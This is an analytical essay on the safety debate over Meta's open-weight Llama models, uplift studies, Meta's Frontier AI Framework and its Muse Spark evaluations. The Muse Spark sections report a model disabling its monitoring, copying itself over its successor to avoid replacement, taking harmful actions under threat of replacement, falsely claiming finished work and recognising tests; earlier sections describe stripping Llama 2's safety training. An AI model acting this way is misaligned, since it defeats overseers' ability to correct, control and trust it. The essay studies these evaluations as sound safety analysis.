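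Meta's version refused almost every openly malicious request, while the altered version nearly always tried to help. All but one of the participants found the altered version much more useful. No participant gathered everything they would have needed in the one to three hours they had, though one came very close. Both models also invented facts and references, which wasted a lot of the participants' time. The researchers, who already knew the answers, could get all the key information from the altered model in less than an hour.

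The comparison between the two versions shows that safety training was blocking something, so removing it made a difference. It doesn't show how much Llama 2 added to what participants could have found without it, because no group had only the internet. Gopal and colleagues used published sources to draw up the checklist for scoring participants, so an expert could find the information online. A control group would have shown whether a beginner could find it as quickly without Llama 2.

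The researchers anticipated this objection and wrote that they weren't claiming that a model supplies information people couldn't get elsewhere. They argued that people use chatbots for things they could look up because it is easier, and that someone who thinks a plan looks feasible is more likely to try it. This argument is reasonable, but it doesn't depend on the hackathon. After the paper came out, one of the researchers agreed that a comparison group with only internet access would have made the study substantially more rigorous, and that the study did not show that existing open models significantly raised the risk from non-experts. The researcher still believed that more capable open models would.

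### The trail of citations

*Propaganda or Science*, posted on LessWrong in late 2023 by an anonymous blogger called 1a3orn, was the most thorough attack on the bioterrorism argument. It proposed that any claim that open models make biological weapons easier to build should be backed by evidence that a model provides information people can't easily get elsewhere, and that a lack of information is what stops them from building the weapons. The main obstacle to building an atomic bomb is probably getting refined uranium, so governments restrict uranium rather than physics textbooks. If the hard part of a biological attack is materials or laboratory work, a chatbot that provides information removes only a small part of the difficulty.

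1a3orn then traced every citation about biological weapons in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI. Some led to statements by Anthropic, including Amodei's 2023 Senate testimony, that relied on unpublished tests. The rest led to one exercise in which students without scientific training had questioned chatbots about pandemics, again with no comparison group. 1a3orn gave Anthropic's statements some weight but thought nobody should base a law on data outsiders can't see.

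The post also pointed out that Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism, had funded several of the organisations in this chain of citations. 1a3orn suggested that the foundation had either funded honest research that happened to leave out the control group, or funded papers it could cite in support of a ban it already wanted, and thought the truth might lie between the two. The second explanation is speculative, but even if it is wrong, an experiment that could never have come out in favour of open models is poor evidence against them.

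Many of the safety researchers who replied accepted the point about evidence, but objected that the policy paper had never called existing models too dangerous. It had recommended only that developers assess each model and be willing to keep it private. One argued that a model clever enough to help cure cancer would probably also help a bioterrorist. A supporter of open models agreed that "AI isn't useful for making bioweapons" would eventually be a losing argument, but added that paper and electric light are also useful for making them.

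Critics caused some of the confusion themselves. Another reader complained that people kept switching between the risks of existing models and those of future ones. According to this reader, one of the hackathon study's authors had just claimed that the release of Llama 2 had already harmed everyone on Earth. Nothing in the study supports that. Claims like this made it easy for Meta's defenders to treat the whole argument as panic about a chatbot that provided roughly the same information as a library.

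### Measuring marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues tried to make the dispute measurable. They argued that anyone who says open models worsen a particular kind of misuse should answer six questions: who the attackers are and what they would do; how common the harm already is; what defences already exist; how much risk an open model adds; how easily people could defend against that added risk; and which assumptions the answer depends on.

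Kapoor and colleagues assessed the marginal risk of open models in two cases. In early 2024, they judged it low for attackers looking for software flaws, because attackers already had automated tools for this and defenders could use the same models to find and fix the flaws first. Keeping models closed might not have prevented much misuse either, since security engineers also look for flaws and a company can't easily tell them from attackers. The second case was fake sexual images of real people. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk considerable here, because open image models had made such images far easier for non-experts to create, some of the models ran on a phone, and there were already many victims. This harm is serious, but it isn't a catastrophic risk, and Llama, a text model, had little to do with it.

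They then checked seven earlier studies of misuse against their list and found six incomplete, including the hackathon. They noted that an incomplete study may still be right. Two studies from early 2024 did compare language models against internet access, and neither found that the models significantly increased access to the information needed for a biological attack. At the end of that year, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the research and concluded that the popular fears went beyond the available evidence. These findings are the best reason to think that the Llama models of the time added little risk.

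The framework has limits that matter for this dispute, most of which Kapoor and colleagues stated. It can't assess dangers that nobody has thought of, it doesn't weigh risks against benefits, and it excludes scenarios in which AI takes over. It also doesn't settle what a company should do when evidence is missing. Meta's supporters could say that nobody had demonstrated much marginal risk, so there was no reason to withhold a useful model. The critics could answer that a company can still publish a model later if it turns out to be harmless, but can't withdraw a published one that turns out to be dangerous. That favours caution when the possible harm is very large, but it doesn't favour waiting forever, because researchers and small firms lose something every year they go without the model.

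The US Commerce Department had to choose between these positions in 2024, after President Biden ordered a report on open weights. Its telecommunications agency, NTIA, considered restricting them, promoting them, or monitoring the risks while building the ability to respond. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* favoured monitoring. It advised the government not to restrict open weights "at this time", but to collect evidence and keep the option of restricting certain classes of model later.

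Meta's side could fairly count this as a narrow win. The NTIA (2024) fact sheet of 30 July limits the advice to currently available systems, and the agency admitted that its report offered relatively little insight into future releases. In a passage quoted in Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024), the agency called the marginal risks and benefits extremely difficult to quantify, even with perfect predictions of what models would be able to do. It also wrote that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks. A policy of waiting for evidence works only if someone is collecting the evidence and can act on it in time, and the agency was still recommending that the government develop the capacity to do so.

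### Meta's defence

In 2023 Meta mostly defended Llama as a contribution to research. It said outsiders needed access to powerful models to make them more robust and reduce problems such as bias and misinformation. In his July 2024 letter, Zuckerberg went further and claimed that open AI would be safer than the alternatives.

Transformer, an AI policy newsletter, reported that he treated accidents and deliberate misuse separately. He argued that open systems are less likely to cause unintended harm, including through loss of control, because they are transparent and many people can examine them. As for misuse, he expected governments and large institutions, with their greater computing power, to hold bad actors in check as long as everyone has access to similar generations of models. He also said that Meta aimed to reduce risks before release.

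Outside scrutiny is a real advantage, and Kapoor and colleagues noted that closed developers often retire a model before other scientists can reproduce results obtained with it. But the comparison with ordinary open-source software fails when fixes have to be distributed. When a volunteer finds a security hole in a web browser, the maintainers publish a repair and users install it because they want to be safe. Meta can also publish an improved Llama after someone finds a way to make it give dangerous advice, but the people who want that advice will keep the old version. Scrutiny therefore helps more with accidents than with misuse. Transformer similarly complained that Zuckerberg promised in the letter to reduce risks before release without acknowledging how easily users can undo that work.

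His argument about computing power is stronger than his critics usually acknowledged, at least for cyberattacks. Suppose a bank and a criminal gang have the same model, but the bank can afford to run a thousand copies and the gang only ten. The bank can find and repair most of the flaws in its software before the gang finds them. In an early example from 2024, Google's AI agent Big Sleep found a flaw in an unreleased version of SQLite, a widely used database engine. Meyer (2024) reported in *Meta’s military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI* that the developers fixed it at once, though the Google team called its results experimental.

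However, the bank has to do the searching, and a small hospital with old computers and no security staff may not do it. The advantage is also weaker in biology. Gopal and colleagues pointed out that the virus behind COVID-19 spread around the world in weeks, while countermeasures took more than a year to develop and deploy. Computing power may speed up the design of a vaccine, but people still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to billions of others. If the aim is to keep defenders ahead, Zuckerberg's argument supports giving them the model some months before everyone else at least as well as it supports releasing it to everyone at once.

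On a podcast in 2024, however, he said that it might not be safe to open-source AI after a significant change in its capabilities (Fortune, 2025). This put him closer to the moderate critics than either side tended to admit. Both thought that harmless models should be open and that some future model might have to stay closed, but they disagreed about which models were too dangerous to release and whether Meta could be trusted to decide. His caveat also weakens the argument from precedent, since Meta never promised to publish everything and kept its leading model private in April 2026.

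### Llama in Chinese military research

In November 2024 Reuters reported what looked like a more serious misuse. According to its story in Dawn, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024), six Chinese researchers had used Llama 2 to build ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and supporting military decisions. Some of them worked at institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of the People's Liberation Army. The team hoped to extend ChatBIT to strategic planning and command decisions. Reuters also found a paper in which two employees of a state aircraft manufacturer described using Llama 2 in training for electronic warfare, and another about using Llama for police work.

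Llama's licence prohibited military use and espionage. Meta replied that any use by the Chinese army was unauthorised, but it had few ways to enforce the licence because the weights were public. The episode confirms that a developer can't control how people use a model after releasing it, and that licence prohibitions do little to change this.

There is little evidence that Llama gave China's armed forces much help. The researchers had used one of the smaller versions of Llama 2, which was more than a year old when the story appeared. They had adapted it with 100,000 military dialogues, which Pineau called a drop in the ocean compared with the trillions of tokens that companies train such models on. They claimed that ChatBIT outperformed some models roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4, but didn't explain how they had measured this or specify whether anyone was using the tool. Reuters could not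 confirm what it could do. Meta added that one outdated American model was irrelevant when Chinese companies were releasing their own open models at least as fast as American companies were. Pineau and Meta had an obvious interest in playing the story down, but they were probably right about the marginal risk.

The story mattered more in Washington, where Michael McCaul, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, cited it as a reason to pass export controls on AI. Within days Meta announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama. Lockheed Martin was using it to write code and analyse data, and Scale AI was adapting it to help plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities. Meyer doubted that Meta could have assembled so many partners in a few days just to answer Reuters, but found it awkward that the company was now permitting American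 contractors to do roughly what the Chinese researchers had done without permission.

### What the quiet years are worth

The known misuse of Llama consists of some text useful for fraud, automated flirting, uncensored copies of the model and a military prototype of doubtful value. Much more misuse probably went unnoticed, since no one monitors a model running on a private computer. But a catastrophe would have been hard to miss, and none happened.

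This supports Meta's judgement about the models it had released, but it is much weaker evidence about the kind of risk that worried the critics. A model that raised the annual chance of a pandemic with 20 million deaths by one in a thousand would kill 20,000 people a year on average, yet about 99 decades out of 100 would pass without such a pandemic. Two or three years without one therefore can't show whether Llama was such a model, though the studies with internet comparisons suggest that it wasn't. Researchers have to test what later models can do to find out whether the forecast about them is coming true.

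### Stronger open models in 2025 and 2026

In August 2025, OpenAI retrained its own open models, gpt-oss, as an attacker might, and produced the kind of evidence that had been missing in 2023. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) found in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the altered versions performed worse in biology and cybersecurity than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's threshold for high risk. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss might have slightly increased biological capability.

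OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that, on most of the biology tests, some other open model already scored at or near the same level. That was a good reason to think the release would change little. It also illustrates Bengio and colleagues' worry about small additions, because the next developer can now cite gpt-oss to make the same argument.

Open models have improved quickly since then. The research group Epoch AI estimates that, since January 2026, the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on a broad index of abilities. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated a gap of six to seven months for cyber abilities, where the leading open model was GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai.

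In July 2026, the British and American governments' AI institutes directly tested the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the results look more reassuring at first. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results from ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a complete working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

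The two findings are compatible, because closed models have been improving so fast that a wide gap in scores may amount to only a few months. If the delay stays at about half a year, the hacking abilities that a closed developer finds in its newest model today will be available for download by next summer. Defenders have until then to find and fix the vulnerabilities that the closed model can exploit. This is close to Zuckerberg's picture of well-equipped institutions staying ahead of criminals, but he assumed that everyone would have similar models, whereas here the institutions stay ahead by getting better models first.

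The public evidence on biology is less direct. Amodei told the Senate in July 2023 that, on current trends and without safeguards, there was a substantial risk that AI could supply all the missing pieces for a large-scale biological attack within two to three years. That period has ended with no known attack of this kind, but his forecast was about what models could do, and the people who test them have grown more worried. Leading developers and government institutes now consider a major AI-assisted act of terrorism a credible concern, according to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (October 2026). *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on biological tasks, recommends particular care with open weights because nobody can revoke them or control who has access. It suggests that developers could reserve some of the riskier abilities for accredited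 scientists.

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists who were using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, as CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reported. Keeping Claude's weights private didn't prevent the attempted misuse, but it let Anthropic see what the scientists were doing and cut them off. If they had been running an open model on their own computers, as they may be now, no company would have known.

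The critics' forecast has therefore held up much better than their 2023 evidence. It is harder to say whether Llama's example made matters worse. Meta showed that a large company could give away a powerful model and benefit from it, and Chinese researchers learned from its releases. But the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) describes the spread of Chinese open models as a deliberate strategy backed by state policy and capital, which suggests that China's developers would have published their weights whatever Meta did. The committee also found that those models were already widely used across the American economy and that no American alternative was competitive on price and performance.

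This changes how much risk Meta's own releases add. In 2023 Llama 2 was one of the leading open models, so Meta was adding to whatever danger such models posed. In late 2026 an attacker who can't get a model from Meta can download one from Z.ai or Moonshot, so a Meta model no better than theirs adds little risk. The critics' case would be strongest if Meta again published a model well ahead of every other open one, particularly in biology, where half a year's warning is much less useful than in software.

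## What did Meta's Frontier AI Framework commit it to?

In February 2025, Meta promised not to release a model that gave people significant help towards a catastrophic cyberattack or a chemical or biological weapon, unless it could first reduce the risk. If such an attack would be impossible without a model, Meta promised to stop developing that model until it found adequate safeguards. Meta could decide for itself what counted as significant help, and the promises didn't cover loss of control over AI. Meta added loss of control in April 2026, in a new version of the framework that covers more models but no longer contains an instruction to stop development.

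### The promise in Seoul

A frontier safety framework is a developer's written policy on which capabilities it considers dangerous and what it will do if a model reaches them. Meta agreed to write one in May 2024, when it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The companies that signed had to identify the level of risk they would consider intolerable and publish it by the next summit, in Paris. Meta (2025) published version 1.1 of its Frontier AI Framework on 3 February 2025, about a week before the deadline.

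The Seoul promise is enough to explain why Meta published the framework, so its publication isn't evidence that Meta had come to agree with its critics. But Meta did keep its promise, unlike some other companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counted twelve companies that had published frameworks and six, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, that had promised one but published nothing.

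### From six disasters to three risk levels

Meta started with the disasters it wanted to prevent, because it expected these to change less than the abilities of its models. It chose six. Three were in cybersecurity:

- An AI system breaks into a well-defended corporate network from start to finish without human help.
- It finds and exploits unknown flaws in popular, well-protected software before defenders can fix them.
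- It runs long scams that cause widespread economic damage.

The other three involved weapons:

- People with low or moderate skill make known chemical or biological weapons of medium impact.
- Highly skilled people make biological weapons as harmful as the worst known ones.
- Highly skilled people develop biological weapons with new capabilities.

The framework required each disaster on its list to be plausible, catastrophic, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Each also had to be "net new", meaning that nobody could already cause it at that scale or cost with existing tools.

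For each disaster, Meta wrote one or two threat scenarios describing how someone might use a model to cause it. In one scenario, a small group with little training learns to do complex laboratory work. Meta then listed abilities a model would need for this, such as PhD-level proficiency in the relevant specialty and skill at explaining technical material to beginners. It withheld the detailed steps for security reasons.

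Test results would place a model at one of three levels:

- **Moderate:** The model gives no significant "uplift", Meta's term for help beyond what people can get elsewhere. Meta may release it.
- **High:** The model gives significant uplift towards a threat scenario but isn't enough to carry one out. Only a core research team may use it, and Meta won't release it unless safeguards bring the risk down to moderate.
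- **Critical:** The model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a threat scenario, and Meta can't sufficiently reduce the risk in the planned deployment. Only a few experts may use the model, and Meta stops developing it until it finds adequate safeguards.

### One model's path through the procedure

If Meta had been training a model in mid-2025 that proved very good at laboratory troubleshooting, it would first have had to decide whether the framework applied. The framework's introduction covered models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, but its glossary covered only those that exceed them. A model about as good as the best rival would therefore have met the introduction's definition but not the glossary's.

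If Meta decided that the framework applied, its staff would have compared the model with similar ones and tested an early version for the abilities on the list. Meta admitted that it had no fixed set of scores for this and left the decision to experts. If they found all the listed abilities, Meta might then have run an uplift study, which compares people who have the new model with people who don't.

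The result would depend heavily on what the comparison group was allowed to use. Suppose 10% of volunteers could plan the laboratory work correctly with textbooks and the internet, 35% if they also had a rival's chatbot, and 40% with Meta's model. Meta's model would add 30 percentage points over textbooks and the internet alone, but 5 over the rival's chatbot. Under Meta's definition of an uplift study, the comparison group has "existing AI models", so Meta would have used the second comparison. It set no figure for significant uplift because it thought the science was not good enough to support one, so senior staff would have had to decide whether 5 points was significant.

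If they decided that it was, the model would be high-risk and Meta would need safeguards. The framework's examples were further training, filters against misuse, checks against sanctions lists, blocking by location and gradual release. These could work for a chatbot on Meta's servers but would do little for a downloadable model, whose users can get round them. To take the high-risk level seriously, Meta would therefore have to keep such a model's weights private. This was a real concession, because Meta had argued for openness for years.

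If testers used the model to complete the whole threat scenario and concluded that nobody could have done so without it, Meta would pause development and look for other barriers to the disaster. For example, the group might still be unable to buy a necessary ingredient. Meta would then add a scenario about buying ingredients to the framework and test the model again, and its risk rating could drop from critical to high.

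This step makes sense, since a plan is no use to people who can't get the materials. But it means a company that has just found a dangerous ability in an expensive model has to look for reasons why the ability might not matter. Meta could also have avoided rating a model critical by planning a narrower deployment, because a model was critical only if Meta couldn't reduce the risk "in the proposed deployment context". An unnamed leadership team would make the final decision on release, and it would also weigh the benefits of any model rated below critical.

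### What the first version left out

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that wanted binding safety rules, praised Meta for keeping its promise and for admitting that some models might be too dangerous to release. Its main complaint was that the framework covered only misuse, although experts were predicting that AI agents would be a major trend of 2025.

The omission followed from Meta's definitions. A threat scenario described how a "threat actor" would use a model, so it could not cover a model that acted against its developers' wishes. Meta mentioned deception and automated AI research only as things that might distort its tests or make a model stronger later. It said it wanted to focus on urgent risks instead of theoretical ones that "may not plausibly be presented by the technology we are actually building". This was close to LeCun's position, although he had mostly argued about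 takeover and Meta's list included cyberattacks and pathogens.

The Center for AI Policy also asked whether a model would still "uniquely" enable an attack if another model, or a small team of human experts, could do the same. Under the framework's glossary, a model was critical only if the threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model". This partly answers the question, because Meta's model would not be critical if the attacker could use an equally capable rival model.

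A good argument for the test is that it applies the idea of marginal risk, but it creates a problem when several companies use it at once. Suppose two companies finish equally dangerous models in the same month. Once one company releases its model, the other model's uplift over "existing AI models" may be close to zero. Each company can then say truthfully that its release changed little, even though neither model would be public if both had held back.

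Meta also didn't specify whether it would compare its model with a rival's chatbot, including its safeguards, or only with the underlying model's abilities. A chatbot that refuses dangerous requests and bans suspicious users gives an attacker much less help than the same model without safeguards. The loophole was fairly small if Meta took those safeguards into account, but otherwise it could have published the weights of a model whose only equal was protected by them.

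The group also objected that Meta would do nothing unless a model had all the abilities needed for an attack, so help with a single important step wouldn't count. This was only half right, because the definition of the high level covered significant help with key tasks. But Meta's first round of tests checked whether a model had all the listed abilities, and a model that lacked one might never have reached the uplift study that would have revealed such help.

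The group's last complaint was that no American law required Meta to follow its own policy. California's SB 53 has since changed that. Stelling and colleagues note that the law allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. It would be hard to prove that Meta had broken a promise about "significant" uplift, because Meta decides what is significant.

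### SaferAI's ratings

Stelling and colleagues did their study at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. They scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria, from 0% for no mention of a practice to 100% for an exemplary commitment. The criteria came from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have developed their methods over decades, so low scores were to be expected. Two researchers scored the frameworks first, and two more checked the scores for consistency.

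| Area | Meta | Median | Highest company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 23% | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 27% | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) |
| Reducing risks | 20% | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) |
| Governance | 15% | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) |
| **Overall** | **21%** | **18%** | **34% (Anthropic)** |

Meta came fourth, one point ahead of Google DeepMind. G42, an Emirati company, came third, and the researchers disclosed that SaferAI had helped write its framework. Meta's best score was 41% in risk modelling, which means working out step by step how a model could lead to a disaster. This was the highest of any company, because Meta had published concrete threat scenarios and most others had not. Stelling and colleagues also singled out Meta and OpenAI for publishing criteria for which risks to include, though neither company explained why the risks it left out did not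 meet them.

These results contradict the complaint that Meta's document was empty. Its threat scenarios were specific enough for outsiders to criticise, and the Center for AI Policy's objections depended on that detail. But 41% is below the study's mark for a "moderately addressed" criterion. The study also measured whether a company had made a commitment, and could not check whether the commitment was well designed or whether the company kept it. Scorecards that also counted research and testing put Meta well behind Google DeepMind, although the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) later moved Meta up from sixth to fourth.

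Governance was Meta's weakest area, and Meta ranked ninth of the twelve companies on it. The researchers criticised the industry for having no senior executive to manage risk independently. Only Anthropic described such a role in detail, and G42, Cohere and Microsoft mentioned something similar, so this criticism applies to Meta. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit. Meta's framework described no internal audit of its decisions, no board oversight and no procedure for employees to report a breach. The researchers also criticised companies for weakening their commitments between versions without explanation, which couldn't apply to Meta's first version.

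### The second version

Meta replaced the framework on 7 April 2026, the day before it launched Muse Spark. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* differs from the first version in these ways:

| | Version 1.1 (February 2025) | Version 2 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| **What makes a model high-risk?** | Significant uplift towards a threat scenario | It could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario |
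| **What happens at the high level?** | "Do not release", unless safeguards reduce the risk to moderate | "Deploy with mitigations" that reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
| **What happens at the critical level?** | Stop development until Meta finds adequate safeguards | Continue only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels" |
| **Is loss of control covered?** | No | Yes, with two outcomes |
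| **What about use inside Meta?** | Planned internal use influences which tests Meta runs | Regular risk assessments, with summaries for authorities "as appropriate" |
| **Who decides?** | An unnamed leadership team | The chief AI officer or the director of alignment and risk |
| **Can staff report breaches?** | No procedure | Yes, through a confidential procedure still in development |
| **What must Meta publish?** | No required safety report | A safety report for each frontier release |

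The new wording makes it harder for Meta to excuse a dangerous model by pointing to its rivals. A model "substantially contributes" to an outcome if it is a material factor in it. Meta also redefined "net new" to cover disasters that people could not cause with existing tools and without general-purpose AI. Under that definition, a rival's chatbot no longer counts as an existing tool, which is similar to the rule in SB 53. The correction is incomplete because, under Meta's definition of an uplift study, the comparison group still has existing AI models.

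Meta also widened the definition of a frontier model, so that it no longer excludes a model for being slightly less capable than the best rival model. A model now qualifies if it is likely to be more capable than Meta's earlier models in one of the dangerous areas, or if Meta used at least 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations to train it.

Replacing "Stop" with "Develop with Mitigations" made less practical difference than the labels suggest. The first version already let Meta resume work once it had found adequate safeguards, and the body of the second lets development continue only after safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate or lower. The second version's table of risk levels is looser, requiring only "acceptable levels", which it doesn't define. The first version also made a pause the automatic response to a critical finding, while under the second, outsiders would find it harder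 to tell whether Meta had paused at all. Meta promised to justify each change in a log, but the log describes the change of label without giving a reason.

The section on loss of control is the largest addition. Meta defines the term much as the international report by Bengio and colleagues did, as a loss that people cannot feasibly reverse. Meta tracks two safeguards that it thinks would have to fail before many loss-of-control disasters could happen: the ability to test a model properly before deployment and the ability to monitor it afterwards. It doesn't try to list the disasters themselves. Testing could fail if AI research sped up until new abilities appeared faster than anyone could check them, or if a model behaved well only when it recognised a test. Monitoring could fail if a model disabled its monitors or learned to avoid them.

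Meta gives a model harder tests once the model passes certain checkpoints, such as reliably completing software tasks that would take a professional at least two hours. These tests check, for instance, whether it can do the research of a senior engineer at Meta or carry out a hidden task without being detected. Meta left two other dangers for further research because it thought the tests for them were too immature. One is that people come to rely on AI so much that they can no longer supervise it. The other is that a model copies itself elsewhere or gathers money and computing power, which Meta describes as "an instrumental means" to the model's objectives.

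Those last words are a version of the claim Russell put to LeCun in 2019. Meta also assumed in a footnote that losing control of an AI system would eventually lead to catastrophic harm, because it wasn't realistic to expect the system always to perform as intended. Within five months of LeCun announcing his departure, Meta's written policy contained an argument he had spent years rejecting. Meta still rated the danger from its existing models as low, so it had accepted only that the problem was worth testing for, which is less than its critics believe.

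Meta's promises on internal use matter because a model could escape control or speed up AI research before any customer saw it. Meta now says it will regularly assess the risks of using its frontier models internally and report faster if their dangerous abilities grow at an unprecedented rate. But it promises to send the authorities a summary only "as appropriate", which lets Meta decide when to send one, and it did not promise to publish one.

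Naming decision-makers is an improvement because someone can now be held to account, but these decision-makers are not independent. The chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, runs the division that builds the models, supervises the director of alignment and risk, and approves deployments. He, the director and an internal governance team receive every employee report that Meta has broken the framework. Meta promised to protect employees who make these reports from retaliation and gave the board a general oversight role, but it did not create the independent risk executive that SaferAI had looked for.

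### What Meta found in Muse Spark

Muse Spark was the first model Meta assessed under the new version. Fortune (2026) described the model's benchmark results as competitive but not dominant, so it might have fallen outside the old glossary's definition of frontier AI. Meta announced a safety report on launch day, 8 April, and promised full details of its tests. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* is dated 28 April, nearly three weeks later.

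The report rates the model's chemical and biological risk as high before safeguards. Muse Spark did substantially better than human experts on some tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, and Meta couldn't rule out that it would help with an attack. The company therefore added filters, ways of detecting persistent misuse and long-term monitoring of suspicious activity. With these in place, the system gave safe answers to 98% of the requests in BioTIER, a test of dangerous biology. The figure was 75% for GPT-5.4 and 59% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Meta tested both through developer interfaces, so the results don't reflect any extra protections in the consumer apps.

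That is far above the framework's example of a passing score, which is 80% for ordinary requests and 40% when people use typical tricks to get round refusals. A model could meet the 40% figure even if the tricks worked more than half the time. Muse Spark was also weaker against persistent attackers in a broader test of forbidden requests. An AI attacker that adapted its approach over several messages succeeded 45% of the time, compared with 32% against Claude Opus 4.6.

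Meta rated the cyber risk moderate or lower, because Muse Spark solved 65% of a standard set of hacking challenges on the first try and Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 93%. It gave loss of control the same rating, mostly because the model wasn't capable enough:

- **Speeding up AI research:** Muse Spark reached medal standard in 16% of a set of machine-learning competitions. Meta's reference level for concern was 60%.
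- **Working in secret:** In 26 exercises, the model had an ordinary task and a hidden one. It completed both 36% of the time without a monitor, 9% with one, and less than 2% when the monitor could also read its reasoning. Here too the reference level was 60%.
- **Leaking information:** In one exercise, an email assistant had to leak confidential information by working out which messages someone was monitoring. Muse Spark did considerably better than the human baseline, although it did worse than people in three other tests of stealth.

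The most worrying result came from Agentic Misalignment, a test in which a model acting as an agent can do something harmful to achieve its goal or avoid replacement. Meta reported that Muse Spark took the harmful action 47.7% of the time, compared with 51.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0% for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The framework gives 50% as an example of the highest acceptable rate. Meta published that figure one day before the launch, so outsiders can't tell whether it chose the limit before it saw the score. In Meta's defence, its AI app didn't yet let the model act as an agent, and it presented the test as preparation for later versions.

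Meta also brought in Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception and sabotage. In one scenario, Muse Spark read company messages and learned that its goal conflicted with its developers' wishes, that they were monitoring it and would shut it down and retrain it if it didn't comply. It also learned where to find the monitoring settings. Meta said the model tried to disable the monitoring at "significant rates" but gave no number. In another scenario, with strong instructions to pursue its goal, it often copied itself to a new server and replaced the model due to succeed it. When Apollo removed the strong pressure, the model still misled people or concealed something in 8% of cases on average. The rate rose to 30% when it had an impossible coding task and could falsely claim to have finished.

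Meta argued that such simple, artificial scenarios provide little evidence about the real world, where a model would face working monitors and other obstacles. This is a fair objection to treating the results as forecasts, but a weaker reason for reassurance, because the model acted on the motive and opportunity that the scenarios gave it.

A further problem with the evidence was that Muse Spark often recognised when it was being tested. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page lists the model as having the highest rate of such evaluation awareness the organisation had observed. The model sometimes gave being in a test as its reason for behaving honestly. Meta found that the awareness affected behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them about dangerous abilities. On tests of dangerous abilities, the model almost never voiced suspicion. But a model can notice a test without mentioning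 it, and Apollo Research (2026) expects more capable models to be better at hiding what they have noticed. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI also speculated about being in tests, so Muse Spark was unusual only in how often it did so.

Three months later, Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) described an updated model that outside developers could use as an agent. The model's score on the hacking challenges had risen from 65% to 93%, and Meta could no longer rule out a high cyber risk before safeguards. Its rate of harmful actions in Agentic Misalignment had fallen from 47.7% to 1.1%. Meta kept the loss-of-control rating at moderate or lower.

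The case for that rating had become harder to check. In April Meta could rely mainly on what the model was unable to do. By July the model's score had risen from 29% to 55% on a test of whether it can discover and get round the limits of its environment, so Meta's argument depended more on the model's good behaviour. Good behaviour in a test is harder to interpret when the model can recognise that it is being tested. The fall to 1.1% may mean that Meta trained the model well, or partly that the model had become better at recognising the scenario.

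Publishing the weights would be even harder to justify. Meta's April assessment did not consider what attackers could do by retraining the model, because users had no access to the weights. The safeguards that reduced the biological risk were refusals and monitoring, which Meta could not enforce once people had downloaded the weights. Under the second version of the framework, before an open release Meta must test what attackers could do by training the model further, and must still find the risk moderate or lower. Meta also promised to update a model's safety report if it changed the model from closed to open release.

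## How did Mark Zuckerberg answer the safety case in 2025 and 2026?

By 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, unlike LeCun, no longer treated the dangers of superintelligence as imaginary. He argued that the greatest danger was a few companies or governments controlling it, and that people would be safest if everyone had it. He therefore opposed a coordinated slowdown, in which companies or countries would agree to develop frontier AI more slowly. His argument is fairly good for cyberattacks, at least in the long run, but much weaker for engineered pandemics and for AI systems that nobody controls.

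### The letter of July 2025

According to Transformer's *Does Zuck believe in superintelligence?*, Zuckerberg tried to convince Elon Musk in 2014 that it made little sense to talk about dangerous superintelligence when neural networks were still so far from it. By 30 July 2025, he thought superintelligence was close. In a letter, Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, he wrote that the company's AI systems had begun to improve themselves, slowly but undeniably. He wanted to give everyone a personal superintelligence to help them pursue their own goals. He wrote that others in the industry wanted to automate all valuable work centrally and leave humanity living on a dole.

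Zuckerberg mentioned safety only briefly. He said superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns", which he didn't specify, and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, took this as a sign that Meta might publish less, and the following April Meta kept Muse Spark's weights private. Zuckerberg's view of the danger had changed more than his proposed remedy, and he had already cited his worry about concentrated power to defend Llama in 2024.

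Transformer gave Zuckerberg credit for the caution but doubted that he understood what superintelligence would do. It quoted Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, who pointed out that "everyone" includes business owners, who would use a personal superintelligence to automate other people's work if they could. Adler was writing about jobs, but his point also applies to safety. If everyone has a powerful tool, the outcome depends on billions of separate decisions, and few people may want the result.

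### "Pacing the Frontier"

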